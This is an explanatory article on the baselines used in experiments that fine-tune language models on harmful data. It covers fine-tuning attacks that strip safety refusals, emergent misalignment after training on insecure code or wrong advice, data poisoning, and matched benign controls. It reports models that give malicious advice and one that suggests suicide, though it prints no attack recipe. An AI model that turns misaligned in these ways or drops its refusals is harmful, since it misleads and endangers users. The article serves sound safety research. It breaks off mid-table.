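# Choosing the baseline in experiments on harmful training data

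## The models in a harmful-data experiment

In a harmful-data experiment, researchers train a language model on harmful material, such as instructions for crimes, wrong medical advice or program code with security holes, and then measure how much worse it behaves than a baseline. The baseline is commonly either the model before this training or a second copy of that model after the same training on harmless material, and the result can depend on which one the researchers use.

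*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) includes all the models in a small medical experiment. The researchers gave a chat model with half a billion parameters 93 prompts describing urgent clinical situations, and searched its answers for phrases that tell the user to get help at once. They found such phrases 29.0% of the time. They then trained one copy of the model on incorrect medical advice and another, which they called a placebo, on correct advice with identical settings. The copy trained on incorrect advice recommended urgent care less often than the original, by between 8.6 and 29.0 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). The placebo's interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so the researchers could not distinguish its change from zero. Bad advice did damage compared with either the original model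 or the placebo. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the placebo's interval lies above zero. If correct advice did raise the rate, the gap between the two trained copies is wider than the fall from the original model.

### Training in stages

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes on examples.

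In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. The resulting model continues text well, but as Türkoğlu points out in *Large Language Models* (2026), that does not make it helpful, truthful or safe. Developers therefore train it further. They show it example answers to copy. They also have people rank its answers, train a second model on the rankings, and use that second model's scores to guide more updates. Safety training is the part of this process that deals with requests the developer does not want the model to fulfil. It teaches the model refusal, which means declining and giving no substantive help. The chat models that the public uses have normally been through safety training.

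Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, by the developer or by anyone else with access. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it down compactly. Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. With θ for the current weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

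−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Training shifts the model's weights until the target answers become likely replies to their prompts. The formula doesn't refer to harm, so the same procedure can fit a model to cookery tips or burglary tips, and researchers can run it twice and change only the answers. Many of them use LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

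Fine-tuning also takes much less computation than pretraining. For GPT-3, an early large model, Türkoğlu cites 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

### Scoring misbehaviour

The oldest kind of test in this field measures how often a model complies with requests when the only safe response is to refuse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses one such test, SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories and scores a model by the percentage it fulfils. Researchers who study attacks report a corresponding figure, the attack success rate, which is the percentage of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants.

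Reading thousands of answers takes people too long, so a second language model, the judge, usually labels them. SORRY-Bench comes with a small judge model, trained on 2,640 human-labeled answers, that outputs yes or no. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 grade answers to 330 harmful instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that score 5. Answers that score 4 don't count toward that rate, so they also reported the average score.

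Refusal tests are of little use when a model gives a harmful answer to an innocent question. One standard question of this kind is what the model would do as ruler of the world. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well it accords with human values, and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) prints the usual judge prompts and the usual cut-offs, which count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence cut-off is needed because training can damage a model's ability to write sense, and gibberish may score low on alignment without showing any harmful tendency.

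The rate of bad answers depends on whether refusals count towards the total. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour. It keeps refusals in the total for dangerous content, where refusing is the right answer, and drops them for invented facts, where a refusal leaves nothing to check. Suppose 100 coherent answers include 40 refusals and 12 bad answers. The rate is 12% with refusals included and 20% without them. Fine-tuning often changes how much a model refuses, so this choice can change a comparison even when the number of bad answers stays the same.

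The judge and the cut-off matter at least as much. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one fixed set of answers under different settings. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. A rate from one paper therefore makes a poor baseline for a model in another. Models in a comparison need to be tested with the same prompts, judge and cut-off, or the difference between their rates may come from how they were measured.

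### The model that would have existed

A misalignment rate of 10% after training on harmful data is hard to interpret by itself, since the model may have scored 10% beforehand. Researchers want to compare the model with its counterfactual, the one that would have existed without the harmful data.

Research on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples, has made the idea of a counterfactual fairly precise. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the ideal version as removing the examples in question from the training set, retraining by the same procedure, and seeing how the result differs. *GUDA* (2026), on image-generating models, uses the word in the same practical sense, for a comparison between models trained with and without a group of data, and makes no claim about a deeper causal structure. In harmful-data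 experiments too, the counterfactual that matters is a model that somebody can, at least in principle, train and test.

But "absent" does not pick out one model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the influence of a training example has no definite value until one has fixed three things: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a model. Influence is then the expected value of

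B(counterfactual model) − B(actual model),

where B is the measured behaviour. They tested this on a simple image classifier, small enough for exact calculation. Deleting an example and giving it a different weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, although both calculations were exact. No better estimate would have removed the disagreement, because the two procedures answer different questions. Li and colleagues did not study the swap of harmful examples for harmless ones, but the argument carries over to it easily.

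Suppose researchers fine-tune a copy of a model on 6,000 medical questions with wrong answers, producing the **harmful-data model**. They can compare it with either of two counterfactuals, depending on how they remove the harmful data. If they remove the whole set, the counterfactual is the **untouched model**, which gets no fine-tuning. If they keep the questions and replace the wrong answers with correct ones, the counterfactual is a **matched benign control**, a copy that goes through the same training on data that resemble the harmful data except for the harm.

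The right baseline depends on the question. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service wants to know how far a customer's model can drift from the one it approved, so the untouched model is its natural baseline. Someone who suspects that wrong answers in themselves make models malicious needs the control. The harmful-data model differs from the untouched model both in the harm and in having been trained on 6,000 more examples, so comparing those two cannot separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the training.

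The distinction between the two baselines matters because training on harmless data can also change a model's score. Qi and colleagues found that popular, harmless datasets weakened refusal, though less than harmful ones did. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that purely benign examples can compromise safety training. Harmless data can also affect a model's answers to questions that contain no harmful request. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, and the judge marked 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned.

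### Four kinds of study

Researchers meet this choice in four lines of work, each with its own habits about baselines.

In a fine-tuning attack, someone with permission to fine-tune a safety-trained model uses harmful examples to stop it from refusing. Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour on unrelated prompts after training on a narrow harmful task. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on other subjects. Domingues and colleagues also require that the change be a real change in behaviour and not a loss of ability.

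In data poisoning, harmful examples make up a small share of an otherwise ordinary training set, so removing them leaves most of the training data unchanged. *CANARY* (2026), a study of how to detect such contamination, filled that share first with harmful medical advice, then with a harmless change of persona, and then with random tokens.

Unlearning tries to undo the effect of unwanted data on a model that has already learned from them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for work that uses a model retrained without those data as its standard. Much of the research called unlearning does not apply this standard.

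### Which model counts as untouched

An "untouched" model has not had the training under study, but it has had other training. It may be a pretrained model that has never learned to refuse, a safety-trained chat model, or something in between. The term "base model" obscures these differences because researchers use it in different ways. Türkoğlu uses it for a model that has only been pretrained, while Fraser and colleagues use it for the chat models they fine-tuned, which had already learned to follow instructions.

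The intermediate case is the "helpful-only" model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o whose developers at OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the later training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. Before any harmful fine-tuning, it already scored 7% on the paper's misalignment test. Its bad answers, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, came from a few narrow areas, and it showed no general malice.

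The effect of the starting model depended on the training method. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice, both ended up with similarly high misalignment. They also ran reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for incorrect ones, on two versions of another OpenAI model, o3-mini. The helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They guess that the initial model matters more when the training material consists of that model's own output.

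On a refusal test, the starting model would matter whatever the method. The helpful-only version already complies with nearly every harmful request, so an attack that eliminates most of the chat version's refusals could change the helpful-only version's score by only a point or two.

Pretraining also affects the baseline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data differed in how it portrayed AI, among other things. The models had different misalignment rates before any harmful fine-tuning, and all four became misaligned after it. Each is a legitimate untouched model, but because their starting rates differed, the same final score would mean a different change for each.

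The same weights can have several baselines. Qi and colleagues list more than one initial harmfulness score for GPT-3.5 Turbo because their fine-tuning datasets came with different system prompts, and the unmodified model was less harmful with some prompts than with others.

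## How the measured change splits in two

Researchers who have tested an untouched model, a matched benign control and a harmful-data model on the same prompts have three rates of bad behaviour, and each pair of rates gives a difference. The **total change** is the harmful-data model's rate minus the untouched model's. The **training effect** is the control's rate minus the untouched model's, which is what this kind of training does without the harmful content. The **content effect** is the harmful-data model's rate minus the control's, which is what the harmful content adds. With U, C and H for the rates of the untouched model, the control and the harmful-data model,

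H − U = (C − U) + (H − C),

or in words, total change = training effect + content effect. The control's rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the equation holds for any three numbers. The arithmetic is safe, but people can still go wrong in what they take the two parts to mean.

### An invented example

Take some invented rates. The untouched model misbehaves on 2% of the test prompts, the control on 12% and the harmful-data model on 40%. The total change is 38 percentage points, with a training effect of 10 and a content effect of 28:

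38 = 10 + 28.

Harmless data of the same kind would have produced about a quarter of the rise, and the harm in the data accounts for the rest.

Now leave the untouched model at 2% and the harmful-data model at 40%, but put the control at 35%:

38 = 33 + 5.

A team that tested only the untouched and harmful-data models would report a rise of 38 points in both cases, and its readers would probably blame the harmful content. They would be mostly right if the control was at 12%, but mostly wrong if it was at 35%, because the harmless version of the data would then have done nearly as much damage.

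The parts can also be negative. If harmless training lowered the rate from 2% to 1%, the training effect would be −1 and the content effect 39, which is more than the total. The medical experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues may be an example.

The control's rate enters both parts with opposite signs, so any error in it moves points from one part to the other. If a poor match or ordinary variation between training runs makes that rate 3 points too high, the measured training effect rises by 3 points, the content effect falls by 3, and the total does not change.

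### The same design in drug trials

Medical researchers have long run trials with both a no-treatment arm, which corresponds to the untouched model, and a placebo arm, which corresponds to the control. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 such trials, with 2,900 patients. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American text of an international guideline on drug testing, explains why both arms can be useful. If a placebo, such as an ointment base without the drug, may itself do harm, a no-treatment arm lets researchers measure the total effect of drug plus base. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in 60 people who had given up statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, because of side effects. Each received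 twelve one-month bottles in random order, four with statin tablets, four with placebo tablets and four empty, and rated their symptoms daily on a scale up to 100. The average was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins. The total increase of 8.3 on statins therefore splits into 7.4 for taking a tablet and 0.9 for the drug inside it, and the researchers could not distinguish the 0.9 from zero. A trial with only a placebo arm would have found almost no effect, even though these people did feel worse on statin tablets than on no tablets. Placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants had in fact found no extra symptoms on statins.

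The training effect can also be reported as a share of the total, but this share becomes unstable when the total is close to zero. In the invented example, the share is 10/38, or 26%, with the control at 12%, and 33/38, or 87%, with the control at 35%. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate such a share for each patient, but some patients had a total close to zero, and dividing by it gave absurd results. The average share was 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. Pooling the patients before dividing gave 0.90. Averaging shares over several models will cause the same problem if one of the models has barely changed.

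### Floors, ceilings and joint effects

The harmful content might add a different amount to another control, although "the harmful content adds 28 points" makes the figure sound like a property of the content alone.

One reason is that a rate cannot go above 100% or below zero. If the control already misbehaves on 95% of the prompts, harmful content can add at most 5 percentage points, however potent it is. If the untouched model never misbehaves, harmless training cannot lower its rate, so a training effect of zero could hide the fact that the same training would have made a worse model safer.

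There may also be a joint effect, in which the harm does more or less because of what the training has already done. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested for such an effect with a painkiller in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*. They gave 48 healthy volunteers four painful injections of salt water in the jaw muscle, two of which also contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Within each pair, they announced a painkiller for one injection and did not mention one for the other. This let them measure the effect of the drug alone, the expectation alone, and both together. They measured relief as the reduction in the area under the pain curve. The two separate effects added up to 6,279, but the drug and the expectation together produced only 5,455.

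An ordinary trial would subtract the placebo effect of 1,626 from the combined effect of 5,455 and estimate the drug's effect at 3,829, but the drug alone had an effect of about 4,650. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.049) and appeared only in the half of the volunteers with large placebo effects. Lund and colleagues mention a ceiling effect as one possible contributor. If models behave similarly, a large training effect could make the content effect look smaller than it would under gentler training.

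Researchers studying harmful data cannot fully copy this experiment. They cannot fine-tune a model on harmful content without fine-tuning it, so they have no equivalent of the drug given in secret. The content effect therefore includes any joint effect of the training and the harmful content. The 28 points measure how much the harmful content adds when the model is being fine-tuned anyway.

### Measuring against headroom

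One remedy for ceilings is to compare each rise with the room that was left for it. The **headroom** of a rate is one minus that rate, and the headroom formula is

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

Rises from 2% to 12% and from 70% to 80% are both 10 points, but the first uses up about a tenth of the headroom (10/98) and the second uses up a third (10/30). Domingues and colleagues use the formula in their benchmark, EMERGE, because it makes behaviours that start from very different rates easier to compare.

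Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the formula to a 1925 paper on insect sprays by the entomologist W. S. Abbott and, in medical statistics, to a 1958 paper by the physician Mindel Sheps. For example, if 12% of unsprayed insects die and 40% of sprayed ones do, then 88 of every 100 insects would have lived without the spray, and the spray killed 28 of those 88, or 32%. For a language model, the fraction is the share of otherwise acceptable answers that the training turned bad.

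This interpretation holds only if the change never works in the opposite direction, meaning that the spray saves no insects and the training corrects no bad answers. This is easier to check with models than in medicine, where no patient can both take and skip the same dose. Researchers can give both versions of a model the same prompts and count how many answers got worse and how many got better, though they need several answers per prompt because a model's answers vary.

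The difficulty comes when someone applies the formula to each part of the split. In the example with rates of 2%, 12% and 40%, the content effect is 28 points. As a fraction of the untouched model's headroom, that is 28/98 = 0.29. As a fraction of the control's headroom, it is 28/88 = 0.32. If every step uses the untouched model's headroom, the parts still add up:

10/98 + 28/98 = 38/98, or 0.10 + 0.29 = 0.39.

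The two steps don't add up to the total if each is measured against its own starting rate. Their sum is then 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42, while the total is still 0.39. Harmless training has already turned some good answers bad, so fewer are left for the harmful content to change, and the same 28 points are a larger fraction of them.

What does combine neatly is the share of good answers that stay good. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, call this the survival ratio, and it equals one minus the headroom fraction. Survival ratios multiply:

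88/98 × 60/88 = 60/98.

Either denominator is defensible. Dividing by 98 keeps the two parts of the total comparable, and dividing by 88 gives the share of the control's good answers that were lost because of the harm. But if a paper reports "0.3 of headroom" without giving the starting rate, readers have to guess which denominator it used.

The formula also works poorly when a rate falls, because the score can drop below −1. A rise from 10% to 70% scores 60/90 = 0.67, but the fall from 70% back to 10% scores −60/30 = −2. Sheps recommended dividing a fall by the old rate instead, which gives −60/70 = −0.86. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe a measure that uses the original denominator for rises and Sheps's for falls, so it always lies between −1 and 1. This measure could be useful where harmless training makes a model safer.

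### Ratios, differences and other training settings

The choice of scale can even decide which part looks bigger. An odds ratio, which appears below, compares the odds of a bad answer (bad answers divided by good ones) in two models. The invented rates of 2%, 12% and 40% give:

| Scale | Untouched model to control | Control to harmful-data model | Untouched to harmful-data model | How the steps combine |
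|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 points | 28 points | 38 points | They add |
| Ratio | 6.0 | 3.3 | 20 | They multiply |
| Odds ratio | 6.7 | 4.9 | 32.7 | They multiply |
| Headroom fraction, own starting rate | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.39 | The survival ratios multiply |

The harmful content raised the rate by nearly three times as much as the harmless training did. But the harmless training had the larger effect as a ratio, since it multiplied the rate by 6 and the harmful content multiplied the result by only 3.3. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who writes that harmful content caused "most" of a change has to say whether they are comparing differences or ratios.

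Ratios are also unstable when the untouched model rarely misbehaves. If its rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, the total ratio would rise from 20 to 80, although the total change would grow by only 1.5 points. If its rate were zero, the ratio would be undefined.

The scale also affects what researchers conclude about training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the number of passes through the data. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example from outside AI in which a treatment raises one group's score from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both scores rose by 5 points, but the first doubled and the second increased by a third.

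For models, suppose that the rates of 12% for the control and 40% for the harmful-data model came from one pass through the data. After several more passes, suppose the control reaches 56% and the harmful-data model 70%. The content effect has halved, from 28 points to 14. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the standard formula for this kind of interaction on the difference scale. With harmful or harmless content as one factor and heavy or light training as the other, it is

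(harmful, heavy) − (harmless, heavy) − (harmful, light) + (harmless, light) = 70 − 56 − 40 + 12 = −14.

The effect of the harmful content is the same fraction of the control's headroom under lighter and heavier training (28/88 = 14/44 = 0.32), although in absolute terms it falls from 28 to 14 with heavier training.

No scale avoids this in general. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale, additive or multiplicative. So when a content effect measured in points shrinks as training gets heavier, the shrinkage may come from the choice of scale rather than from how models learn.

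Huitfeldt and colleagues think that the mechanism should guide the choice. If harmful data spoil a fixed share of the answers that would otherwise be good, however many are already bad, the headroom fraction stays the same across settings but the difference does not. Their argument is about drugs and patients, and they call its assumptions strong. Testing whether fine-tuning works this way requires training the control and the harmful-data model together at several settings. The FDA guideline warns that a trial of a single dose gives no information about lower doses, and a content effect measured at only one learning rate and one number of passes has the same limitation.

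### The case for each baseline

The argument for using the untouched model as the baseline is that it shows how much training changed the model that users will talk to and regulators will have to judge. A control that exists only in a laboratory makes no difference to either group. If the rate of bad behaviour rose from 2% to 40%, the model is 38 points worse than the one the developer approved, however that increase is split. The untouched model is also a fairly uncontroversial baseline because it already exists, whereas another team might build a different control and get a different content effect.

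When a model is tested before and after training, the training caused the total change, apart from sampling noise. Stored weights don't change by themselves, and researchers can test the old and new versions on the same day with the same judge. The FDA guideline says that studies comparing patients with their own earlier state have no internal control, since a patient might have got better or worse anyway, but this problem mostly doesn't apply to models. Researchers still can't tell from the comparison which feature of the training was responsible.

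Researchers need the control to make a claim about the harm itself, because subtracting the control's rate removes the effect of the rest of the training. Gupta and colleagues criticise work on misalignment for not measuring simpler explanations. Fine-tuning can make a model forget part of what it had learned, including its safety training, and such a model may look on a test like one that has acquired bad aims.

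Besides the model they trained on unpopular tastes in art and music, they trained one on odd but innocuous scatological text, and the judge marked 4.52% of its coherent answers as misaligned. They call such rates a "benign-shift baseline". These are rates after training, so one would still have to subtract the untouched model's rate to get the effect of training. Even so, someone who finds 6% misaligned answers after training the same model on harmful data, with the same test and judge, can attribute little of that rate to the harmfulness of the data. Gupta and colleagues do not demand this evidence of every study, because they think a claim about how a model behaves needs less support than a claim about why it behaves that way.

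A more serious objection applies to studies that report only the content effect, because they leave out the harm from ordinary training. The harmful-data model went from 2% to 40%, and the control went to 35% on data that nobody would have thought to screen. Such a study would report only the 5-point difference, or perhaps no detectable effect after allowing for variation between runs, and readers could easily conclude that fine-tuning on this sort of data is safe. Harm from ordinary training is arguably worse news than a large content effect, because a company can at least look for harmful examples and remove them.

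Defenders of the control can reply that 5 points is the correct measure of the harmful content's effect, and that the paper never claimed to assess fine-tuning in general. This is a good defence of the number, but it doesn't justify leaving the training effect out of the paper.

The choice of baseline often depends on what someone can do about the problem. Suppose a company that sells fine-tuning is considering a filter to replace harmful examples in customers' data with harmless ones. If the control's rate is 12%, a perfect filter would lower the rate from 40% to 12%. If the control's rate is 35%, the filter would lower it only to 35%, and the company would do better to change the training itself or test every model afterwards. Refusing to fine-tune would keep the rate at 2% in both cases. So the content effect measures how much a perfect filter would lower the rate, and the total change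 measures how much refusing would lower it. The split was also useful to people in the statin trial. After a doctor and a nurse had discussed each participant's own results with them, half of the 60 were back on statins six months after the trial, according to Howard and colleagues.

Once a team has trained a control, reporting both comparisons takes little extra work, because it already has the untouched model and only needs to run the test on it. Adding a control takes more work for a team that has used only the untouched model, because it requires another training run. The three raw rates are the most useful results to publish, since readers can calculate every difference, ratio and headroom fraction from them but can't recover the rates from a headroom fraction alone.

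## How a matched benign control is built

Subtracting the control's rate removes only the effects that the control shares with the harmful-data model. If the two training runs differ in anything besides the harmful content, the effect of that difference stays in the content effect and looks like damage from the harmful content. Building a control therefore mostly means matching the two datasets on mundane properties.

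In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues describe a method that gets much of this right from the start. They chose a topic such as medical advice, listed subtopics so that the questions would vary, and had GPT-4o write harmless questions on each. GPT-4o then answered every question twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error. The answers with errors became the harmful dataset and the correct ones the baseline dataset. Both datasets have the same questions, the same size, and answers from the same model.

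The experiment that began research on emergent misalignment is harder to match. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 simple requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o did so 0% of the time, according to the press release on the *Nature* version of the paper, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A matched control would measure how much of this increase of about 20 percentage points comes from the security holes.

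### What to hold fixed

For the insecure-code dataset, a mismatched control could mislead in these ways:

| Hold fixed | What a mismatch would be mistaken for |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Bad behaviour that one model had before training looks like an effect of the security holes |
| Prompts and topic | An effect of training on programming requests looks like an effect of the holes |
| Answer length and format | An effect of longer answers, or of answering in code, looks like an effect of the holes |
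| Number of examples and steps | More training looks like worse data |
| Learning rate | Larger updates look like more potent data |
| Seed | Luck in a single run looks like an effect of the data |
| Source of the answers | The habits of whoever wrote the answers look like consequences of the harm |

Researchers can easily give the control the same starting model and learning rate when they run the training themselves, but less easily when a company runs it for them. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's interface, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before, whereas their open models complied with more. They suspect that OpenAI builds safety measures into the fine-tuning process. If a provider applied such measures only to datasets that looked suspicious, the harmful-data model and its control would be trained differently even if the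 researchers chose the same settings for both.

The control's topic matters because fine-tuning changes some answers more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Across twelve combinations of model and harmful dataset, prompts further from the training data drew less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07). If harmless training also acts mainly on nearby prompts, a control trained on cookery questions may not change the answers that training on secure code would have changed.

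The same researchers tested format by rewriting datasets without changing their content. For example, they turned a question about blood donation with a wrong answer into a request for a function that decides who may donate, and put the wrong rule in the code. Misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% when the format changed, and they conclude that advice data have a much stronger effect than code data. So a control made of ordinary advice would be a poor match for insecure code even if all the advice were good.

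Even the speaker labels in the training data can matter. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned pretrained models that had not been through chat training, and changed only the names of the two speakers. With the labels "User" and "Assistant", the probability of a misaligned answer was 58.2% after training on insecure code and 2.6% after training on secure code, the control. With "User_1" and "User_2", it was 5.6% and 1.6%. The effect of the content was 55.6 percentage points with the first pair of labels and 4.0 with the second. The control's rate changed by only one point, so a test of both pairs on harmless data alone would have suggested that labels hardly matter. Researchers can't use benign runs to correct for a mismatch of this kind, because the labels have most of their effect when the training data is harmful.

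Two datasets with the same number of examples can still provide different amounts of training. Fraser and colleagues cut Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers, to 14,624 examples to match the size of Dolly, another such set. At the same batch size (the number of examples per update), this gives the same number of training steps. But Dolly has more tokens, and fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on it cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for Alpaca. Each token in an answer contributes to the training objective, so length has to match as well.

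The number of unique examples has a large effect of its own. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 unique examples produced little misalignment in the insecure-code experiment, while 6,000 produced a lot. A control with 500 examples of secure code might look harmless simply because it was small.

Matching the seed is easy but accomplishes less than it seems to. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses the same seed to split both datasets in each aligned and misaligned pair, so both have the same 4,100 training prompts. Domingues and colleagues go further and train each harmful-data model and its control with the same seed, but this does not justify their inference that chance in training cannot explain a difference between the two. A shared seed can give both runs the same order of examples and the same starting values for the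 LoRA matrices, but the answers differ from the first update, after which the same random choices may help one run and hurt the other. Fraser and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their seeds, and the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests.

The source of the answers is probably the easiest item to overlook. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o generate incorrect advice in eight subjects, and each dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. They attribute the gap to the process that generated the advice. Li, Dai and colleagues point to the format to explain a similar gap between other advice datasets and insecure code. The advice and the code differed in both respects, so we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

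Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the effect of which model wrote the answers. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer 6,000 trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers and another on Qwen's, keeping the instruction in the training data. When they put the same instruction in front of unrelated test questions, the first copy gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time and the second about 22%. The questions were identical and all the answers were wrong, so the ten-point difference comes from which model wrote them. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 2.1% after training on its own answers and 18.4% after training on Qwen's, while Qwen's rate was about the same whichever model had written the answers. A team that took its harmful answers from one model and its harmless ones from another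 could mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the harm. The model that writes the answers also has to be well-behaved, because Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that traits can pass from one model to another through data that never mention them.

### The controls for insecure code

Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with three others, each chosen to test a different explanation of the result.

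| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 0% | |
| Insecure code | About 20% | |
| Secure code | None | Training on code has this effect, secure or not |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security class | Almost none | Insecure code has this effect in any context |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost none | A model that stops refusing also becomes malicious |

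The secure-code model is the matched benign control. Its rate was zero, so the training effect is zero and the content effect is the full 20 points. The choice of baseline doesn't change the size of the effect here, but the secure-code model provides evidence that neither fine-tuning itself nor training on Python accounts for the result.

The secure-code set matches the insecure one less closely than most descriptions suggest. Domingues and colleagues, who used both sets in their benchmark, found that under 5% of the insecure-code prompts also appear in the secure-code set, although The Decoder and Dubiński and colleagues both describe the prompts as the same. This was the only one of the benchmark's thirteen pairs without matching prompts. The mismatch probably does not undermine the main finding, because both sets request the same sort of code and the gap in misalignment is large. Wang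 and colleagues also partly addressed the problem by having GPT-4o write both correct and insecure answers to the original prompts. The insecure answers again produced misalignment.

The second comparison keeps the same code but changes the requests, so that the user explains that the vulnerable code is for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching students about security. Almost all the misalignment disappeared, so insecure code can't be enough to cause it in every context. Betley and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent intention behind an answer matters, because insecure code helps a teacher who asked for it but not a novice who is given it without warning.

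Dubiński and colleagues later found that this holds only for ordinary test questions. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom version with different seeds, and misalignment on the usual questions was again close to zero. When the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, as the training requests had, the rate rose to 7.1%. Seven copies trained on secure code stayed near zero on both kinds of question. For GPT-4o the classroom rate was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model. In GPT-4.1, the innocent context made the damage from insecure code harder to find but did not make the code harmless.

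The third comparison model was trained on harmful data, so it isn't a benign control. Betley and colleagues trained it to accept harmful requests, using data from earlier research on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). They used it to test whether the insecure-code model had simply lost its habit of refusing. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but volunteered malicious answers to innocent questions, whereas the jailbroken model accepted most harmful requests and rarely gave such answers.

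### What the referees wanted

The published *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper contains a long argument about these comparisons. One referee praised the set of controls but asked for another that used harmless code full of alarming words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload", in case the model was reacting to vocabulary.

Betley and colleagues declined to run it. They had already removed comments and checked variable names. The words "kill" and "exploit" did not occur in the data, and "payload" occurred five times in 6,000 examples, each time in a function call. This is a good answer, because a model can hardly learn from words that aren't there. They also argued that the classroom dataset contains the same code, so any effect of the vocabulary should have appeared there too. That argument is weaker, because the classroom requests might, as the same referee had suggested, give the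 model a harmless context strong enough to override whatever the code would otherwise teach. Such a context could also override any effect of the vocabulary.

The referee had more success with a second experiment. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the evil instruction. The referee wanted this experiment moved to the appendix unless the paper added controls. Betley and colleagues added two, one with numbers GPT-4o had generated under no special instruction and one with numbers generated under a similar but benign instruction. Neither produced emergent misalignment. Both controls match the process that produced the answers, which matters even more when readers can't see the harm in the data, as in some cases of data poisoning.

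The referee also thought the main finding unsurprising, because earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activations. Training on a narrow dataset might therefore easily stop the model refusing harmful requests of any kind. Betley and colleagues replied that the jailbroken model has lost its refusals yet behaves differently from theirs. The evidence supports their reply, though it comes from one way of jailbreaking a model.

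### Four kinds of benign control

Besides secure code and the classroom requests, researchers use two other kinds of harmless data, which differ in how much they share with the harmful dataset.

| Benign control | Shared with the harmful data | Still different, apart from the harm |
|---|---|---|
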